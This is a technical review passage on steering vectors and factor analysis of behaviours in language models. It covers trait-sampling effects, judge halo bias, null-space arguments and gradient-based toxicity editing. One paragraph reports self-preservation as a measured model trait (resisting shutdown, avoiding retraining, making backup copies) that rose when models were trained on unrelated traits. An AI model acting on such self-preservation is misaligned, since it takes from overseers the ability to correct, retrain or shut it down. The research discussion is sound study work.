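*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) steers towards one behaviour at a time and scores 67 behaviours after each intervention. Two separate sets of prompts gave similar tables of side effects, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. If a few directions drive most of the behaviours, the table should have low rank, and its main patterns should match the loadings from a factor analysis of the same behaviours across trained models.

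### How the choice of traits creates and hides factors

PCA ranks dimensions by their variance in the sample, and the researcher chooses the sample. Suppose that fantastical roles and office roles lie a distance of 4 apart in persona space. If a fraction p of the roles are fantastical, the variance between the two groups is 16p(1 − p). This is 4 when half the roles are fantastical, but only 0.76 when 5% are. If warm and cold personas differ along another direction with a variance of 1.5 in both samples, PCA ranks that direction second when half the roles are fantastical and first when 5% are, although the network is the same.

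Other lists give different leading dimensions. When Lu and colleagues replaced their roles with 240 traits, the first component ran roughly from conscientious to impulsive. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) used 385 traits and found an intellectual and a social dimension, which explained 37% and 22% of the variance. Differences between the models and methods may also have contributed to these different results.

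In factor analysis, a factor can be identified only if it affects at least three columns, so a trait that appears in only one can't form its own factor. Self-preservation seems to be such a trait. Its loadings on Hunter and colleagues' three factors are all near zero, the largest averaging −0.07, yet training for harmless traits raised it more often than any other worrying trait. Training a model to claim sentience, for example, raised it by 1.10. Hunter and colleagues might well have found a fourth factor if they had tested separately for resisting shutdown, avoiding retraining and making backup copies.

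Their quality checks could also have concealed common factors. They removed or rewrote questions whose sample answers differed on several unintended traits. This helps each test measure only its intended trait, but it may also make traits that usually occur together look less correlated than they are.

### Prompts and judges

The wording of a test alone can produce a common factor. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models and found that one component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in questionnaire scores. It correlated strongly with tests of empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty, among others. It seems to reflect partly how readily a model claims inner experiences and partly its preference for socially desirable answers.

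In a second run, the researchers asked the models to answer as a typical human. A score based on the questions where this reduced disagreement between models correlated at 0.86 with the component. Much of the apparent difference in personality between models may therefore come from how they interpret questions about themselves.

The direction that represents the assistant persona also varies with language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, the persona axes for 30 other languages have an average cosine of 0.743 with the English axis. Swahili has the lowest, at 0.378. Two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886 with each other, so correcting for sampling noise raises Swahili's cosine with English only to about 0.41. An axis estimated from English prompts is therefore a poor guide to the model's persona in Swahili.

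Judges can add a common factor to the scores through the *halo effect*, in which a good impression on one trait raises the scores for others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this in essay marking. After allowing for the quality of the essays, a language model's scores for different qualities still had an average correlation of 0.264. The judges were generally no worse than the more halo-prone of two human markers. But if the scores for 19 unrelated traits all had this correlation with one another, the first component would account for 30% of the variance, even though the models being judged had no common factor.

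Hunter and colleagues' design limits this problem because the judge scores different answers for different traits. The judge could still favour a model's general style in all of them. A second judge scored 1,200 of the answers, and the rank correlation between the two judges' scores was 0.92. This rules out quirks of the first judge as the main explanation, but not biases that both judges share.

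Some differences between judges matter less for factor analysis than for comparing average scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* that switching the judge model could change leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. If a lenient judge adds the same amount to every score, the covariances don't change. But if leniency pushes most scores to the top of the scale, little variation remains, and the analysis can miss a real factor. Assigning different judges to different traits would help distinguish real factors from halo effects, where a judge's overall impression influences its score on each trait, because one judge's halo could not then link all the traits.

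## Does steering success show that the right direction was found?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that successful steering doesn't show that the right direction was found, because infinitely many other vectors would have had the same effect. By their argument, a vector that makes a model's text more polite when added to its activations isn't necessarily the model's politeness direction.

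### The argument

A toy network, adapted from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), shows the problem. It has one input x, three activation coordinates and one output y:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 2h₂ + h₃.

Suppose that x is how rude a prompt is and y is how rude the reply is. Adding any of these vectors to h raises y by 1:

| Vector | How it raises y |
|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | moves h exactly as a ruder prompt would |
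| (0, 0, 1) | uses coordinate 3 only |
| (0, ½, 0) | uses coordinate 2, which is otherwise always 0 |
| (7, ½, 0) | does the same, and also changes coordinate 1, which has no effect on y |

Someone who sees only the output can't tell these vectors apart, even though the first and last have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 and the second and third are at right angles.

Venkatesh and Kurapath make the general argument in five steps:

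1. Adding αv to an activation changes the outputs by about αJv when α is small. Here J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the activation. The outputs are the *logits*, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token.
2. There is a non-zero vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. The set of all such vectors is the *null space* of J.
3. Since J(v + v₀) = Jv, adding v₀ to the steering vector doesn't change its effect.
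4. Any multiple of v₀ would do as well, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect, and they point in different directions.
5. The outputs therefore can't show which of these vectors represents the trait.

In the toy network, J = (0, 2, 1), and its null space contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, −2). Step 2 is the doubtful one, since step 1 is a standard approximation and steps 3 and 4 follow from the first two.

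### Does an invisible vector exist?

The toy network must have a null space because it has three coordinates and only one output. A language model has more outputs than coordinates, perhaps 50,000 compared with 4,000. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that J could then have full rank and no null space, but they argue that its *effective* rank is lower, counting only singular values above some small fraction of the largest. However, directions with small nonzero singular values still affect the outputs. If a direction has a hundredth of the effect of v, adding it at the same length changes little, but adding it at a hundred times the length changes the outputs as much as v does.

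The architecture also makes exact null vectors rare. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) notes that the derivative of each block's output with respect to its input is the identity matrix plus a term for what the block adds. A change along some direction therefore disappears only if the block's contribution cancels it exactly.

Steering along a few exceptional directions has little or no effect. Before computing the logits, a transformer rescales the final activation to a standard length, so stretching that activation changes almost nothing. Tracing the stretch back through the layers gives one direction at the steered layer that has almost no effect on the next token. This direction depends on the prompt, and steering along it can still affect later tokens through the altered activations in the layers between. In GPT-2, adding the same number to every coordinate has no effect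 at any strength, for any prompt, because every layer subtracts the average of the coordinates before using the activation. Llama and Qwen, the model families that Venkatesh and Kurapath tested, don't subtract this average.

Steering uses one vector for many prompts, so v₀ would have to be null for all of them. The proof derives a null vector from one prompt's J, which is then used as if it were null for every prompt. An appendix gives the correct condition, that v₀ must lie in the intersection of all the null spaces, with an example in which the prompts share 896 null dimensions out of 4,096. But prompts aren't guaranteed to share null dimensions, and two randomly oriented subspaces of 896 dimensions would have only the zero vector in common.

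J varies between prompts. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) computed J from the middle block to the last block of four language models, on 96 texts that ranged from Swahili encyclopaedia articles to recipes and contracts. For each model, the average of the 768 matrices differed from the individual matrices in both singular values and singular vectors. That couldn't happen if J were the same everywhere, but it doesn't show how much the directions of low sensitivity overlap.

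The evidence for an approximate null space is better. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a related matrix had very low effective rank in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. That matrix describes a single prompt, with the model's nonlinear parts frozen, so it doesn't show that different prompts share the insensitive directions. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) averaged J over 1,000 prompts in Gemma-2-2B and found that its singular values fell quickly. On one of their two benchmarks, simple classifiers read concepts from the activations better after they discarded the 768 least sensitive of the 2,304 directions. They warn that these "quiet" directions aren't necessarily an exact null space. Averaging can also hide sensitivity, because a direction that raises an output in half the prompts and lowers it equally in the rest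 has an average effect of zero.

### Low variance is not low sensitivity

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of the null space from the covariance matrix of activations on 200 prompts. With one activation per prompt, that matrix has a rank of at most 200. At least 3,896 of Llama's 4,096 directions will therefore appear to have zero variance, whether or not the network uses them.

More prompts would not solve the problem, because covariance measures where activations vary, while J measures what the later layers respond to. Ostrow and colleagues prove that, in general, one cannot be inferred from the other. Suppose that only coordinate 1 affects the output on average, and that activations have a variance of 0.01 on coordinate 1 and 1 on coordinate 2. Coordinate 1 then accounts for about 1% of the variance. Swapping the two variances raises its share to about 99% without changing J.

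In the toy network, coordinate 2 has no variance, yet the output is more sensitive to it than to any other coordinate. A null-space estimate based on covariance would wrongly place coordinate 2 in the null space.

### The behavioural tests

The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each of five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness), Venkatesh and Kurapath computed the difference of means, v, at the middle layer from 50 pairs of prompts. They steered the models on 100 new prompts, and automatic classifiers scored the resulting text for the trait. They then added a random vector at right angles to v and steered again.

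They compared the two sets of scores using *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Two independent sets of 100 scores would give about 0.11 by chance alone, so these results are consistent with the perturbation having no effect on the trait.

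We should expect this result with or without a null space. If politeness depends on a single direction in activation space, a random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions has a component of only about 1/64 along that direction, so adding it will hardly affect politeness even if it changes many other things about the text. The perturbation was also short, with length one, while v kept the natural length of the average difference. If that length were 10, the perturbation would turn the steering vector by less than 6 degrees.

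In a larger test with 50 random vectors per trait, the average d exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of model and trait, reaching 0.29 for sentiment in Qwen. Venkatesh and Kurapath consider these effects too small to threaten the equivalence, but the effects exceed both the threshold the two researchers set and the level expected by chance.

They also compared the difference of means with the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet d never exceeded about 0.25. Similar scores are informative only if both vectors steer the model. If both do, this is stronger evidence, because the vectors come from different methods, but these comparisons don't include the unsteered model, so they can't show whether both steer. The sweep over steering strengths includes the unsteered model, since it starts from zero, but it covers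 only v and its perturbed versions. There is little reason to expect the PCA vector to steer, because PCA tends to find topic and wording when the activations haven't been subtracted within pairs.

For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54, so part of the PCA vector points opposite to v. If the two vectors have equal length and effects add linearly, their total effects would match only if the rest of the PCA vector lay along a direction 1.8 times as effective as v. A simpler explanation is that neither vector changed the sentiment scores much.

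An earlier version of the experiments, published as *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, raises the same suspicion. Its abstract reports that orthogonal perturbations kept 95–100% of the steering effect. One test used random orthogonal vectors *without* v, on formality, politeness and humour, and these scored between 95.6% and 101.5% of what v scored. If v controlled formality, a random vector shouldn't do as well. The score, which was then based on word lists, probably just didn't respond much to steering.

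That version also predicted that scores from equivalent vectors would be highly correlated across prompts. With ten perturbations per trait, the correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. The average scores matched but the scores of individual texts didn't, so the outputs don't appear to have been identical.

### The logit test

Comparing the logits is a more direct test, because the definition of equivalence requires identical outputs, not just similar politeness scores. For this test, Venkatesh and Kurapath made the orthogonal vector as long as v. If it lay in the null space, adding it would not change the steered logits. In most cases, it changed them about as much as steering itself had.

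They also compared this movement with the movement caused by replacing v with a random vector. In Qwen the ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73. A ratio below 1 might seem to show that the perturbed vector preserves part of the output, but geometry alone predicts it. Suppose that all directions matter equally, so that J changes lengths by the same factor everywhere. If v has length ℓ, adding an orthogonal vector of the same length moves the activation by ℓ. Replacing v with a random vector w moves it by

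‖w − v‖ ≈ √(ℓ² + ℓ²) = √2 ℓ,

because random vectors in high dimensions are nearly at right angles. The ratio is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, which is in the middle of the reported range. So the Qwen result is what a network with no null space at all would give.

Venkatesh and Kurapath concede much of this when they explain their behavioural results. They estimate that only 20–25% of a random perturbation, measured by squared length, lies in the null space. They say the rest changes the logits, but incoherently. This is a reasonable explanation of why the trait scores stay the same, but it relies on the scores being too coarse to register those changes, rather than on the directions having no effect on the logits.

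### What remains of the conclusion

A weaker form of step 5 still holds. Outputs show only a steering vector's effect on the text, and a trait score reduces each text to one number. Many vectors will have nearly the same score, so a good score doesn't show that a particular vector is the model's representation of the trait.

This doesn't imply the stronger claim that steering vectors are non-identifiable even for a researcher who can read the activations at one layer. The formal definition of equivalence for this case compares only outputs, so it ignores those activations. In the toy network, comparing the activations for ruder and politer prompts gives (1, 0, 1) and rules out the other three vectors. The difference of means is also identifiable, because unlimited pairs of the same kind determine it uniquely. It may still be confounded, but the confounding would come from the pairs and would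 remain even if J had no null space.

Venkatesh and Kurapath list four kinds of assumption that could restore identifiability. Three of them (independence, sparsity and data from several environments) can also fix the axes of a factor model. The fourth is consistency across layers. They suggest that a null vector at one layer will usually stop being null at the next, which would expose it. But a null vector stays null if it is carried forward correctly. Let M be the derivative of a layer's output with respect to its input, and let J and J′ be the sensitivities of the logits to that input and output. By the chain rule J = J′M, so if Jv₀ = 0, then J′(Mv₀) = 0. Comparing layers can still help if the researcher measures a difference of means at both, but then the new information comes from the activations.

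### Changing the coordinates

A second argument in the paper doesn't need a null space. It extends the earlier point about rotating the residual stream to any invertible matrix A. If the next layer computes a function of Wh, replacing h by Ah and W by WA⁻¹ leaves the product unchanged:

(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh.

The two networks compute the same function, but a steering vector v in the first becomes Av in the second. For example, if A doubles the second coordinate, (1, 1) becomes (1, 2).

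The vector is still unambiguous in a given network, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that applying such a transformation to a frozen model would change its weights. But unless A is a rotation, it can change the angle between two steering vectors and the result of projecting a direction out. The vector has the same effect on the outputs in both networks, because v becomes Av, the sensitivity changes from J to JA⁻¹, and (JA⁻¹)(Av) = Jv.

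### Directions from gradients

One way to avoid null vectors is to build the directions from J itself. In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this for toxicity. They object that directions based on activation statistics may predict toxicity without causing it. Their method has four steps:

1. Generate continuations for 2,000 prompts that tend to produce toxic text, and score each continuation with a classifier.
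2. Mask each token in turn. If the score falls by at least 0.5, label the token toxic.
3. For each toxic token, compute the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the final-layer activation, and scale it to length one.
4. Run an SVD on these gradients, keep the top 1,024 right singular vectors, and let P be the projection onto their span. While the model runs, replace each final activation h with h − βPh, where β sets the strength.

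A gradient has no component in the null space, because moving along a null vector doesn't change the token's probability. At the final layer, the gradient for token y is w_y − w̄, the token's output embedding minus the weighted average of the output embeddings, as in DPO's first step. The classifier evaluates whole continuations, but the directions still come from the embeddings of toxic words.

The samples fit this reading. When a prompt ends by saying someone is "full", Mistral continues with an obscenity, while the altered model writes "of it" and starts discussing economic experts. The toxicity score falls from 0.93 to 0.0006.

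The table gives toxicity in per cent, with perplexity in brackets:

| Model | Original | Gradient method | ProFS | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.4 (7.7) | 31.4 (9.2) | 34.8 (8.9) | 29.7 (9.2) |
| Mistral-SFT 7B | 39.3 (9.0) | 25.9 (12.2) | 28.7 (10.5) | 26.2 (10.8) |
| GPT-J 6B | 50.9 (13.4) | 36.2 (15.3) | 42.3 (16.0) | 34.0 (17.5) |
| GPT-2 medium | 54.3 (30.0) | 53.9 (30.2) | 24.5 (33.5) | 24.6 (34.2) |

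The gradient method reduced toxicity more than ProFS on the three larger models, but raised perplexity more on the two Mistral models. Average accuracy on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge changed by less than half a point. In Mistral, the method worked best at the last layer and had little effect at early and middle layers. Applying it only when a classifier predicted that the next token would be toxic worked even better, with a toxicity of 28.6% and a perplexity of 8.6.

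Singh and colleagues attribute the failure on GPT-2 medium to the limited capacity of small models, but a simpler explanation is that the edit doesn't target toxicity. The model's activations have 1,024 coordinates, so 1,024 singular vectors span the whole space and P is the identity matrix. With β = 0.1, the edit just multiplies the activation by 0.9, which slightly flattens the token probabilities.

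In the other models, 1,024 directions are a quarter of the space. Singh and colleagues don't report what happens when they weaken a random quarter by the same amount. Without that control, it is hard to tell how much of the reduction, or of the rise in perplexity, depends on which directions were chosen. Removing 5 to 14 random directions was harmless in the GLOSS experiments, but that is weak evidence that weakening 1,024 random directions would be harmless too.

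Gradients also have the opposite weakness to activation statistics, because they measure how much a change would affect the output but not, as covariance does, whether activations actually vary that way. In the toy network, the gradient is (0, 2, 1), which lies mostly along a coordinate that never varies. A direction explains the network's ordinary behaviour only if activations vary along it and the output is sensitive to that variation.

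### Which test supports which claim?

Researchers test a direction by intervening on it in several ways, and each supports a different claim:

| Test | Claim it can support | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion: add the vector | pushing this way produces the behaviour | the unsteered model, and random vectors of the same length |
| Removal: project the subspace out | the behaviour depends on this subspace | random subspaces of the same dimension, and subspaces for unrelated properties |
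| Swapping: copy the component from another input | the values that the network computes here carry the behaviour | copying the whole activation |
| Swapping everything else | the subspace carries all of it | copying the whole activation |

Inserting a direction gives the weakest evidence about what a network represents, because it may push activations to values they never reach by themselves. A failure to steer is also weak evidence, since the network may represent a behaviour in a way that one fixed vector can't reproduce. Random controls help show whether the choice of direction matters, but they don't rule out a confound such as informality, because a direction that captured informality instead of the target behaviour would also steer better than a random one.

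*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that swapping can mislead even though it uses values from real inputs. In the toy network, changing the input from 0 to 1 changes the full activation by (1, 0, 1), and the part of this change along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 is (½, ½, 0). Copying only that part raises y by 2 × ½ = 1, the same as copying the whole activation, while copying everything else has no effect on y. Removing v also makes y 0, since it turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x).

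The direction passes every test in the table, although the network never uses it this way. It combines coordinate 1, which varies but has no effect, with coordinate 2, which is always 0 on real inputs but affects the output. We can detect the problem by dropping the ineffective coordinate from v. Swapping along what remains then does nothing, because coordinate 2 is 0 for both inputs. We can also check the swapped activation, which has a non-zero second coordinate that no real input produces. We could detect this with a factor model fitted to the activations, since its only loading vector is proportional to (1, 0, 1).

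Researchers dispute how often this happens in real networks. The first check also depends on the coordinates. The paper notes that rotating the toy network's activations can make v the faithful direction and the other two the misleading pair.

Steering success is weaker evidence that the right direction was found when the direction was trained to have a large effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) studies DAS, the supervised method that learns which part of an activation to swap. Published DAS directions often change the output more than copying the whole activation does, by a median factor of two to three on one benchmark. Copying the whole activation also copies the part that DAS swaps, so the extra effect needs explaining.

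To first order, the effect of copying a change Δ along a unit direction d is (J·d)(d·Δ), where J is the gradient of a single output. Over a full set of orthogonal directions, these effects add up to J·Δ, the effect of the whole. One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. The largest possible effect of one direction is

(J·Δ + ‖J‖‖Δ‖)/2.

In the toy network, with J = (0, 2, 1) and Δ = (1, 0, 1), this is (1 + √10)/2 ≈ 2.08. The best direction has about twice the effect of the whole activation, and the rest of the activation has an effect of −1.08. The best direction is halfway between J and Δ, so it differs from both the direction the activations follow and the direction to which the output is most sensitive.

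DAS is usually trained with a loss that keeps rewarding larger effects, which favours such directions. On a film-review task in a small Qwen model, the learned direction had 3.0 times the effect of changing the whole input, and the factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8 across six small models. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. They report this for 14 models, at the last activation before the output. At earlier layers, standard DAS produced effects even where copying the entire activation had no significant effect. A difference of means doesn't have this bias, because nothing in its calculation rewards a larger effect, but choosing the best of many layers and strengths by steering score can reintroduce some of it.
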